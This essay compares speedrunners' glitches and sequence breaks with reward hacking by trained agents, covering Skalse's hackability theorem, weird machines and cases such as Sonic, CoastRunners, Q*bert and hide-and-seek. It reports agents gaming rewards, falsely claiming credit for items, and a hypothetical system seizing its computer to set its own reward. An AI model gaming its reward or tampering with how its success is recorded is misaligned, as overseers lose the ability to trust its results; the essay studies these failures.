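Skalse and colleagues give a general definition of what went wrong with the checkpoint. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the agent actually receives. Write *J*₁(π) for the value of policy π under the first reward and *J*₂(π) for its value under the second. The two rewards are a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ for which

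*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

For a given environment and set of policies, a pair of rewards is hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the score under one reward and worsen it under the other. In the game, suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the exit and the proxy includes the faulty checkpoint. The loop scores 0 under the true reward and 1.19 under the proxy, while the intended route scores 0.669 and 0.997, so the pair is hackable.

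One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for someone who cares equally about all three. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom equally seems safe even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another when the owner would prefer the second.

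But that holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic half the time, earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy but is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues' main result is a proof that nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable. If the set of policies includes all those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

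This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits discounted). Small changes to a policy that chooses at random can shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. This is still true among only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies, because small changes are still possible within those sets.

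The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. If the policies do not all behave the same way, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The definition is very strict, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. A single disagreement makes a pair hackable, however small it is and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on a true one, but the agent is not going to come across that policy in training. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in 5 out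 of 9 settings. The theorem covers only processes with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The definition is also symmetric, which has an odd result. Checkpoints that work properly still form a hackable pair with the plain exit reward, because the checkpoint reward ranks the intended route first and the exit reward ranks the clip first. The designer added the checkpoints to create that disagreement.

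For sequence breaks, the main limitation is that both rewards apply to the same environment. In the original game, the designer's reward and the program's reward are both 1 for reaching the exit. They therefore give every policy the same value, which makes the pair unhackable, even though the optimal policy goes through the wall.

The definition covers the skip only if the true reward depends on the path. Suppose the designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for reaching the exit after visiting all four rooms. Under that reward the clip is worth 0 and the intended route 0.669, while the program's reward still gives the clip 0.886, so the pair is now hackable. For the true reward to fit the definition, the state must include a record of which rooms the agent has visited. Klassen describes a grid in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the designers likewise enlarged the set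 of states to track the flags.

Skalse and colleagues also count reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. They treat the corrupted reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted reward as the true one. Other researchers distinguish tampering from gaming a reward that the agent leaves intact, but Skalse and colleagues find that distinction somewhat imprecise. If the state captured the effects of tampering, the reward function could penalise it like any other behaviour. Whether the gap is in the measurement or in the reward depends partly on what the designer included in the state.

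### Weird machines

Skalse and colleagues hold the environment fixed, so their theory does not describe the fault in the wall. Computer security has a theory of such faults, based on the idea of a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk, and Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) defines it formally.

Dullien starts from the machine that the programmer would like to have. It has a limited number of states and definite rules for moving between them, and by definition it has no bugs. But the programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes the computer imitate the intended machine. The computer's memory can be in far more states than the intended machine has. Dullien divides them into three kinds:

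- **Sane states** correspond to a state of the intended machine.
- **Transitory states** occur while the program is partway through an intended move, and always lead to a sane state.
- **Weird states** are all the others.

A program normally cannot detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying rules that the programmer wrote for sane states, which usually leads to another weird state. A person who controls the input can steer the computer through these states, so that each input works like an instruction in a programming language that nobody designed. This is called a weird machine, and the *Super Mario World* player who reached the credits by throwing shells was programming one.

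Dullien's example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and releases a secret only to someone who gives its password. He wrote two versions and asked what an attacker could do by changing a single bit of memory once.

One version of the program links its records into a chain, with each record holding the position of the next. The attacker changes one bit so that a link points one place too far along. The program then treats the attacker's stored secret as a password. When the attacker enters that secret, the program clears what it treats as the matching record, which overwrites the victim's password with the number 12. The attacker then enters 12 and receives the victim's secret.

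The other version keeps its records in a plain list and searches it from the beginning each time. Dullien proves that changing one bit in this version gives the attacker no significant advantage. Both programs imitate the same intended machine, so nobody could tell from the design alone which was safe.

In a wall clip, the agent usually starts in one ordinary place and ends up in another, and only the move between them is unintended. Dullien's proof covers this case too, where a changed bit takes the program "from one sane state to another, but along an unintended path". He shows that such shortcuts do not help the attacker much, because someone who could not change any bits could get the same result with at most 10,000 extra steps.

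That is reassuring for a program that protects secrets, but not for a game, because speedrunners use shortcuts to avoid the extra steps. In the example above, saving only 28 steps is enough to make clipping optimal. A program can therefore be secure in Dullien's sense and still have many sequence breaks.

It is not always clear whether a skip leads to a sane state. If the designer's machine tracks only the agent's location, standing at the exit is a sane state however the agent got there, but if it also tracks the rooms visited, being at the exit without having visited any of them matches nothing in the design. A similar case occurs in *Metroid Prime* when Samus reaches the boss Thardus with equipment she should not have yet and finds him lying lifeless. Dullien says that programmers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist, so there may be no way to settle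 whether a state is sane.

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay that extends Dullien's idea, argues that speedrunners succeed by learning to ignore descriptions such as "wall" and "level" and to treat a game as bits in memory. It argues that people find this hard because the descriptions are so useful in ordinary play. The essay suggests that evolutionary AI, which improves programs by trial and selection, is good at finding reward hacks partly because it has no such descriptions to unlearn. The essay does not test this, but the corridor agent fits the suggestion because its states contained nothing about what the door was for.

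## Which known cases of specification gaming resemble a sequence break?

An agent's shortcut is most like a sequence break if the agent gets past an obstacle and still reaches the goal the designer intended. Some well-known cases of specification gaming fit this description, but in others the agent raises its score without reaching that goal.

Most of the best-documented game cases date from 2013 to 2021. Most cases reported today involve language-model agents that cheat on their tasks. The older cases are still worth sorting because it is usually easy to see whether an agent is progressing through a video game.

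### Walls, boxes and deaths

In April 2018, OpenAI launched a competition to train agents on levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), describes an agent that learned to slip through the walls of a level, which let it keep moving right and score more. OpenAI had trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

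*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward with two parts. An agent earns points in proportion to how far right it gets, up to 9,000 at the end of the level. It also gets a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 points and falls steadily to zero over about five minutes. The end of a level is a horizontal position that comes before any boss fight.

Under this reward, each second saved is worth only about 3.3 points. Nichol and colleagues trace a route through one level, Labyrinth Zone, in which the player has to turn back to the left. An average player spends 20 to 30 seconds on this detour, so a wall clip that avoided it would gain at most about 100 points for the time saved. An agent that never got past the wall would lose far more, because it would miss all the distance on the other side. Such failures were common. Agents trained with PPO on the test levels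 alone averaged 1,489 points, compared with 7,438 for human players. The Sonic agent therefore probably gained from going through walls mostly because it got further, rather than because it saved time as a speedrunner would.

The case is a close match for a sequence break because the gap was in the game's dynamics, which let the agent pass through walls that should have stopped it. OpenAI presented it as an example of how "particular reward functions" can lead to odd behaviour, but the reward was not really at fault, since an agent that earned points only for finishing would also have had a reason to go through the wall. OpenAI does not say whether the agent finished the level, although Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reports that it went through walls in the game's water zones to finish more quickly.

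The trick did not decide the contest. When OpenAI published the results in June 2018, the best entry had scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000, and the winners had all used general learning methods. OpenAI took this as a sign that "one can't cheat through this problem". The final test used 11 levels that the entrants had not seen, where knowing about a hole in one particular wall is not much use.

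Another gap in the dynamics appeared in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams against each other with PPO. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 per cent of each game. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for using the objects, but over hundreds of millions of games they developed a series of strategies:

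1. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump over the walls.
3. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.
4. After 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.
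5. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues call riding a box "surfing". An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program applies this force whether or not the agent is on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it moves the box too. A similar fault in *Metroid Prime* lets Samus jump off a track in mid-air as if she were on the ground.

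Using a ramp to get over a wall is hardly a sequence break, since that is what ramps are for. Surfing is much closer to one, because locking the ramps far away protected the shelter only if a seeker on top of a box could not travel. The surfing seekers still did what the designers had asked, which was to see the hiders.

Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the surfing. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* also says that the team did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six stages in the agents' progress but also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent.

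Some hiders found another way to avoid the seekers: running out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. The designers had set a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Like a leaderboard's ban on out-of-bounds runs, the penalty discourages leaving but doesn't make it impossible.

Agents have also rediscovered the deathwarp, in which a speedrunner dies on purpose to reappear somewhere useful. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that go back to places they have already reached and explore from there. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting keys and jewels in chambers full of traps, one version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty.

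### Faults that pay points

The speedrunning comparison is weaker when a fault earns points without helping the agent progress. A key in *Montezuma's Revenge* has been useful both for earning points without progressing and for progressing.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used PPO to train an agent to maximise the game's score. They recorded one demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, much as makers of tool-assisted speedruns do. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the demonstration. Each time at least 20 per cent of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score, the program moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

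The demonstration scored 71,500 points and the trained agent scored 74,500, mainly because the agent picked up more diamonds. Salimans and Chen had not known that a key in the game reappears after enough time has passed. Nearly nine minutes into its game, the agent took the key that had reappeared and continued by a different route from the demonstration.

Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key a "feature", which seems reasonable. The game's programmers may have put it there on purpose, in which case the agent departed only from how the researchers expected the game to work. A speedrunner would probably treat the discovery as a new route option. The agent still made progress by ordinary standards, so there is no sign here that it cheated.

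*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug that can trap an agent using the same key. In a room with a rolling skull, if an agent carrying the key jumps left from a rope and hits the skull's platform, the program takes the key and gives a reward. The agent can then return to the first room, wait for the key to reappear and repeat the process, earning points indefinitely without leaving the level. The loop requires both the bug and the reappearing key, which is harmless by itself.

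*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports an even stranger bug in *Q\*bert*, an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. The paper used an evolution strategy rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the current policy, each with slight random changes, and played one game with each. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next policy, giving the best ones the most weight.

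One of the resulting policies completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game then made the platforms blink instead of moving on to the next round, and the score rose quickly to almost a million points by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. According to Kotaku, players have since reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted runs by stepping on certain blocks just before the level changes, which makes the level's ending repeat.

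The policy could not do this reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games with different starting conditions, and it scored low in 22. Their best *Q\*bert* policy averaged 263,242 points, which is consistent with eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. The best policies from their other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The gap here is also in the dynamics. The game's designers meant the second round to follow the first, and if it had, the score would have remained a fairly good guide to how well the agent was playing. But the agent got no further in the game, so this was not a sequence break. The glitch would help a player competing for the highest score, but a runner trying to finish the game would have to avoid it.

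### Points without a finish

An agent playing the boat racing game *CoastRunners* ignored the race even though the program worked properly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in a set of racing game tests for reinforcement learning, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

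The trained agent never finished the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players, and more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The agent in *CoastRunners* did the reverse of a speedrun. It repeated a few steps of the race and never reached the end, whereas a sequence break skips steps to get there. A speedrunner has to finish for the time to count, and each extra second makes the result worse, so a runner would ignore any target that did not help. The agent had no reason to finish, and each extra lap of the lagoon earned it three more targets.

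The agent exploited a flaw in the reward and did not need a glitch, because the targets reappeared and gave points as designed. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as badly designed reward shaping, since the rewards for targets along the way changed which policy was best. The same targets are mostly harmless for human players because most people understand that they are in a race.

One of the policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved for *Q\*bert* found a similar loop, also without a glitch. After collecting some points, it stopped advancing through the level and waited until an enemy was right beside it. It then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this. The loop looks a little like a deathwarp because the agent dies on purpose, but the death does not move it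 anywhere useful.

An earlier program avoided losing at *Tetris* by pausing the game. Murphy (2013) described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, which he published at a humorous conference, though the program was real. It played Nintendo Entertainment System games without using reinforcement learning. Murphy first played a game briefly while the program recorded the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. The program then looked for numbers that tended to go up, such as the score, the level or the character's position, on the assumption that winning makes numbers rise.

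It combined these numbers into ordered lists. To compare two moments in a game, it compared the first number in a list and went on to the second only if the first was the same, as one compares dates by year and then by month. Finally, it tried many sequences of button presses in an emulator, software that imitates the console, and kept those that seemed to make the numbers rise most.

Murphy's program played *Tetris* badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, and Murphy suspects that this encouraged the program to stack pieces as soon as possible without packing them together. It completed no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. This avoided a loss but also prevented any further progress, so a speedrunner who did the same would never record a time.

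The same program did find some tricks that a speedrunner would appreciate. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it discovered that touching an enemy counts as stomping on it whenever Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him. In one case, Mario began to fall just before a creature hit him from above, and the bounce carried him up to a platform he could not otherwise reach. The trick used a gap in the game's dynamics to progress through the level. In *Bubble Bobble*, the program wasted lives early on, which Murphy thinks looked like "a fast way of warping to the corner". The program defined progress the same way in all three games, so whether it ended up with a useful shortcut or a permanent pause depended on what each game allowed.

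### False records

In the cases so far, the program recorded what happened more or less correctly. The agent in *CoastRunners* did hit all those targets. In reward tampering, the agent instead changes the process that records its success.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. They think this assumption holds in a sealed simulator but not in the real world, where the specification has to exist somewhere, such as in a computer file or someone's head. They give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a system that gives traffic directions is supposed to satisfy users with its directions, but it could also satisfy them by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In the second, more extreme example, an advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high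 value.

In at least one simple case, a game-playing agent earned points by inserting its own name as the author of high-value items. The items may well have been valuable, but the record of who had produced them was false. Slime Mold Time Mold's humorous essay *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* quotes this case from the list of examples that Krakovna and colleagues helped to compile.

A record can also be wrong without any tampering. The score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rolls over to zero when it passes a million. *First return, then explore* reports that the software connecting the game to learning algorithms recorded this as a reward of minus one million, so an agent was penalized for playing well enough to get that far. The researchers fixed the fault, and Go-Explore then beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

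Speedrunning also has false records. The best-known recent example involves *Minecraft*, where players need ender pearls and blaze rods to reach the end. Players can get pearls by trading with creatures called Piglins, and they get rods by killing monsters. Both depend on chance, so even an excellent runner needs luck.

In 2020, moderators examined six livestreams by Dream, a very popular *Minecraft* player. PC Gamer's *A brief summary of the cheating scandal surrounding YouTube's biggest Minecraft speedrunner* reports that he got pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 monsters. The chance of getting pearls is about 5 per cent per trade, so the expected number of successful trades is about 13, and luck would normally change that by only three or four either way. For rods, the expected number is about 153, with a normal variation of about nine.

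The moderators had chosen Dream's luckiest streams, so they had to allow for the fact that anyone's luckiest streams look unusual. *Dream investigation results* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a reader who admired their several corrections. Published accounts give different final odds, but both figures are too low for luck to be a plausible explanation. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* gives 1 in 177 billion, while Defector's *Let's Dive Into This Minecraft YouTuber Speedrunning Drama* gives 1 in 7.5 trillion for the two items together.

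The moderators concluded that someone had modified the game and removed the run. Dream denied cheating at first. In 2021, he acknowledged that his game had contained a modification that raised the odds, but said he had not known it was active during the runs. According to PC Gamer, he explained that a developer had made it for his other videos and had also added it to the software on his own computer.

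The comparison with reward tampering is not exact. Nobody altered the clock, and Dream did collect the items, but the probability of getting them, which is part of the game's dynamics, had changed. A leaderboard time is supposed to measure how fast someone finished the standard game, and these times came from a modified one. An agent that secretly made its test easier would create the same kind of false record as one that wrote a higher score into a file.

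### Where runners and developers draw the line

Speedrunners generally allow a player to do almost anything to a game by playing it, but not to change the game from outside before playing. They accepted SethBling's run of *Super Mario World*, in which he made the processor jump straight to the closing credits, because he did it by pressing buttons in an unmodified game. Dream's run was rejected because his game had been modified, even though the change improved his odds only slightly.

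None of the agents described above violated this standard. The agents in *Sonic*, *Q\*bert* and *CoastRunners* could choose only from the actions their environments allowed, so they could not install a modification as a person can. The distinction between playing a game and changing it starts to matter when an agent can edit files on the computer running its test.

Even an agent that can only press buttons might be able to tamper with its reward. Nichol and colleagues explain that their *Sonic* environment is built on software that uses a data file to locate values such as the score in the console's memory, and the reward can depend on those values. If an agent found a glitch that let it write to memory, as SethBling did with shells, it could change the value that determined its reward. Runners would presumably allow this technique, but it would not help them much because they judge a run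 by a clock outside the game.

AI developers are often stricter than runners about gaps in the dynamics. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the algorithm, reports that the algorithm found an obscure bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* known as the "treasure room curse". In 51 of the 57 runs that got past the first level, the best-scoring sequence of actions relied on this bug. The researchers removed those sequences before the next stage of training so that the bug would not inflate their scores.

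The later Go-Explore paper goes further and ends an attempt as soon as the agent dies. This removes the deathwarp, which runners of many games would consider fair. The researchers had a practical reason, since a fault in their version of the game stopped the agent from reaching the next level on its last life. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* likewise adds a detector to stop its agent from exploiting the bug in the skull's room, because the loop would have kept it from exploring further.

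Other researchers included their agents' exploits in their reported results. Salimans and Chen's score of 74,500 points included the use of the reappearing key. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported the inflated *Q\*bert* scores and listed the discovery of bugs among their contributions. They were testing how well an algorithm could maximise a score, so exploiting the bug counted as a success.

Speedrunners deal with this kind of disagreement by creating separate categories for runs with and without a glitch. AI researchers tend to decide case by case which bugs count, often after seeing what an agent has done, so two scores for the same game can be based on different rules.

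There is more agreement about false records. The *Minecraft* moderators removed a time that did not come from the standard game, and the Go-Explore researchers corrected a score that the software had misread. Krakovna and colleagues also treat tampering as a separate problem. Unlike a high score from an ordinary loophole, a false reward is not evidence that the algorithm solved the task it was set.

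The table lists the main cases with their closest equivalents in speedrunning.

| Case | Gap | Did the agent reach the designer's goal? | Nearest speedrunning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sonic*: slipping through walls | Dynamics | It got closer, but OpenAI does not say whether it finished | Wall clip |
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Dynamics | Yes, the seekers found the hiders | Movement glitch that gets past a barrier |
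| *Montezuma's Revenge*: dying to return to an entrance | Dynamics | It made progress faster | Deathwarp |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: reappearing key | Dynamics, if unintended | It made progress by another route | Newly discovered route |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: key and skull platform | Dynamics | No, it stayed in the same level | Glitch for farming points, useless in a speedrun |
| *Q\*bert*: blinking platforms | Dynamics | Only the first level | Scoring glitch in a tool-assisted run |
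| *Super Mario Bros.*: stomping an enemy from below | Dynamics | It got further through the level | Glitch used to reach a platform |
| *Q\*bert*: luring an enemy off the edge | Reward | No | Farming extra lives |
| *CoastRunners*: circling the lagoon | Reward | No, it never finished | None, as it is the reverse of a speedrun |
| *Tetris*: pausing forever | Reward | No | None, as the run would never end |
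| False authorship of valuable items | Measurement | No, it took credit it had not earned | Submitting someone else's run |
| Taking over the reward signal (hypothetical) | Measurement | No | Falsified time or secretly modified game |

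## Do trained agents find unintended routes the way speedrunners do?

Trained agents have found wall clips and deathwarps that speedrunners would recognise, but they search for them differently. A runner often notices something odd, investigates what in the program caused it, and then looks for a way to use it. An agent in training tends to repeat whatever scored well, whether or not anything odd happened, so it tends to find faults that raise its score soon after it stumbles on them. The long chains of steps that let a player reprogram a game come from people who have studied how the game uses its memory.

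### How speedrunners search

In the 1980s, players of *Super Mario Bros.* found that Mario could pass through a brick wall in World 1-2 and end up in a level labelled World -1. Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025) attributes this to a simple coding error and reports that the glitch inspired players to find dozens more. Speedrunners now call this search "glitch hunting".

Glitch hunters usually search deliberately. Cook and colleagues explain that hunters explore the parts of a game they think are vulnerable and try tricks that caused glitches in other games, because games often share an engine. Even so, people discover many glitches by accident, and it is not always obvious how a new one could be useful.

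Makers of tool-assisted speedruns (TASs) do much of the detailed work. They can save the state of a game, try something, and return to the saved state if it fails. In Gameplay's podcast episode *Speedrun Science*, Eric Koziel says that they inspect a game's running state piece by piece to identify what a perfect run would look like. Other runners then look for ways to do the same things by hand. Runners of *Super Mario Bros.* once thought that many of its tricks were possible only with tools, but they have since learned to perform some of them by becoming more skilful or finding another way to trigger them.

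This can take years. Cold Takes quotes one of the players who made a TAS of *Mega Man 2*, who was stuck on one boss's stage for a year and on another for almost as long. Their TAS was the sixth of the game on the site that published it, and it beat the fifth by 28.21 seconds. Later players cut about another minute.

### A crash that became a shortcut

In March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick accidentally crashed the 1986 sequel *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels* in World 8-4 and posted the crash on Twitter. A crash can be a sign of an exploitable fault, according to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026).

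According to TASVideos, Simplistic6502 then verified that the crash could lead to arbitrary code execution, in which a player makes the game run instructions the player chooses. Threecreepio devised a way to supply those instructions, and web2000 made the first full TAS that used them. In February 2026, HappyLee improved the TAS by nine frames, or about 0.15 seconds.

GamesRadar quotes the runner Kosmic's short explanation of the fault. The game keeps its moving objects in a set of slots. If a player fills the slots in a certain way, the game can load a long firebar, a rotating row of fireballs, outside the memory meant for objects. Doing this twice writes even further out of bounds and starts a chain reaction that would normally crash the game, but a player with extremely precise timing can make it jump to the ending. According to *Mario's Next ACE*, an article in speedrun.com's newsletter,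 the trick saves 17 seconds in a game that the best players finish in under eight minutes.

In April 2026, players announced a way to execute code in the original *Super Mario Bros.* too, 40 years after its release. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports that the trick needs frame-perfect inputs and works only on the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that ran games from disks, or on software that imitates it. The ordinary Nintendo console's memory is harder to rewrite. Kotaku wrote that the trick was not quite a game-changing tool for speedruns yet.

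An agent could easily have caused the first crash, since it only took someone playing the game. But a crash normally ends an attempt early, with fewer points than usual, so training would make the actions that led to it less likely. The runners saw the crash as good news because they knew from other games what a crash might lead to. According to GamesRadar, they replicated it and worked out how to reach the ending within days of finding it.

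Some tricks also depend on knowledge that nobody could get by playing the game. TASVideos describes one in which a player starts *Super Mario Bros.*, swaps the cartridge for *Tennis* without clearing the console's memory, takes a few steps on the court and swaps back. *Tennis* counts footsteps in the same byte of memory that *Super Mario Bros.* uses to set the starting world. *Tennis* also doesn't change the bytes that *Super Mario Bros.* checks to detect whether the console has just been switched on, so the number of steps determines which world Mario starts in.

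A more elaborate version uses *Super Mario Bros. 3* to write a program into memory, because a player can take control of that game in little more than a fifth of a second. *Tennis* clears the part of memory that holds the program, so the player has to play *Tennis* before writing the program. Whoever planned this had to compare how three games use the same console.

### How trained agents search

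A reinforcement learning agent has to take a shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it. Training therefore favours shortcuts that are easy to stumble on, even if better ones exist.

In the earlier corridor with the locked door, going back for the key earned 11 points, and a single jump was enough to get through the door. Suppose instead that the agent must jump at the door six times in a row to get through. The shortcut now takes eight moves: one to reach the door, six jumps, and one to reach the exit. It earns 20 − 8 = 12 points, so it is still the best policy.

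An untrained agent that chooses among its three actions at random takes this shortcut, without a wasted move, with probability 2/3 × (1/3)⁶ × 2/3, or about 0.06 per cent. It is about five times as likely to take the intended route. Each time it takes the intended route, training makes it more likely to turn back for the key and less likely to jump at the door. Once the chance of a jump there falls to 1 in 20, the chance of six in a row is 1 in 64 million. So training will probably settle on the intended route, even though the shortcut is worth more.

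A runner who had seen doors fail to block players in other games might spend hours jumping at this one. The agent lacks that kind of experience unless its designers provide it, for example by training it on several games or giving it a demonstration to learn from.

Researchers can also improve the search by returning agents to earlier places, as Go-Explore does, much like a TAS maker loading saved states. Agents can pool their experience too, as the copies of the *Q\*bert* policy did when the best scorers shaped the next version. But those copies shared only their settings and scores, with no way to pass on an explanation of why the platforms kept blinking. The *Lost Levels* players could divide the work because each understood what the others had found.

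### What the researchers leave out

An agent can find a glitch only if its environment contains that glitch and allows the inputs that trigger it. Cook and colleagues describe several ways researchers remove glitches without necessarily meaning to.

Some researchers replace the game itself. The *Pac-Man* competitions of the 2010s used a researcher's own version of the game, so no entrant could reach the original's "kill screen", a level that a bug makes unplayable. Others simplify the actions. The best programs for *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, ignore the player's character and plan only how the boxes move. This makes the puzzle easier to search, but it also prevents the programs from finding any trick that depends on controlling the character.

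Timing also limits which tricks an agent can perform. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at 59.97 frames per second, but an AI competition based on a similar game asked each agent for a decision only 25 times per second, or once every 2.4 frames. At that rate, an agent playing the original game would have to hold each input for at least two frames, so it could not press a button on one frame and release it on the next. Cook and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not perform a frame-perfect trick, but this is slightly too strong, because a single press could land on the right frame by luck.

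The absence of glitches from many AI results is weak evidence that agents are bad at finding them, because in these cases the researchers had already blocked much of what a glitch hunter would try.

Cook and colleagues also tried giving a program better access to a game. They used *Celeste Tech Training*, a practice version of the platform game *Celeste Classic* that teaches speedrunning techniques such as the spike jump. Spikes in *Celeste* kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so a player can dash up through them from below and touch the floor under the spikes. Touching the floor restores the dash, so the player can then jump off and dash across a gap.

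The game runs on PICO-8, a program that imitates a simple console that never existed. Cook and colleagues first tried to add a way to save and restore the game's state. They could copy most of its memory, but not the record of which instructions it was in the middle of executing. They then used Celia, a tool a PICO-8 user had made for composing TASs. Their program generated random inputs, played them through Celia, scored the result and reset the level.

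Using random inputs, the program rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs. This shows that a program can find a glitch without understanding it. However, the conditions were very favourable because every attempt started in a test level for the spike jump, so the program did not have to work out where in the game to look.

The program also changed its inputs only every fifth frame. PICO-8 has six buttons, which allow 64 combinations, so choosing a combination on every frame for 30 frames gives, in principle, 64³⁰ (about 10⁵⁴) possible sequences. Choosing every fifth frame reduces that to 64⁶, or about 69 billion. This makes a random search much more practical, but it excludes tricks that need finer timing, much as slow polling does.

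Cook and colleagues stress that rediscovering a glitch "is not the same as glitch hunting". To find a different way across the spikes, a program would need something to steer it away from the spike jump. Banning a technique outright is hard because the same trick can appear with different timing or with useless button presses mixed in. They suggest rewarding only routes that are faster than the known one, or giving the program levels that nobody knows how to beat.

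They also built a more general system that can step a game forwards or backwards by one frame and look for previously unseen states. They ran it on three PICO-8 games without modifying the games' code but report no new glitches from it.

### Does the comparison depend on outside knowledge?

Jay Bailey started a short exchange on LessWrong that is mainly about this difference between the two searches. Bailey recommended two videos to people who find it hard to imagine what a powerful AI might do. One shows a TAS of *Super Mario 64* that exploits code quirks to press A as few times as possible. The other shows a glitch that uses the console's hardware properties to make a second glitch more reliable.

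Bailey wanted to illustrate the difference between a "bug-free" program, which works in normal operation, and a secure one, which also works when someone deliberately pushes it into unusual states. He thought the glitches suggest what even slightly superhuman optimisation might look like. By "slightly superhuman" he meant a group of smart people achieving what none of them could achieve alone, which fairly describes the *Lost Levels* players.

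One respondent objected that such glitches are "fundamentally based on out-of-game knowledge about the structure of the game". Players can read a game's code because they are outside the game. On this view, an AI acting in the real world would be in a comparable position only if the world were a simulation and the AI escaped it.

Another reply said that evolutionary methods and deep reinforcement learning are famous for finding glitches from within a game, without any model of how the game works. It also mentioned chess endgame databases.

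The second reply is right about the agents. The agents that slipped through walls in *Sonic*, triggered the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* and surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek had no access to the code. Many human discoveries don't need it either. The player who first got the Ice Beam before fighting Thardus was exploring *Metroid Prime* by playing it, and the player who crashed *The Lost Levels* was also exploring that game through play.

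But these examples are much simpler than the ones in Bailey's videos. People turned the *Lost Levels* crash into a way of finishing the game only by studying the game's memory, and an agent that learns only from its score has no comparable way to do that. The first reply is therefore right about the most convoluted glitches, which were the ones Bailey had in mind.

The chess databases are a weaker example because they contain nothing like a glitch. A program builds such a database by working backwards from checkmates until it knows the best move in every position with a small number of pieces. Some of these moves baffle expert players, but they all use the rules as intended. The databases support Bailey's point about optimisation by showing that perfect play can look strange.

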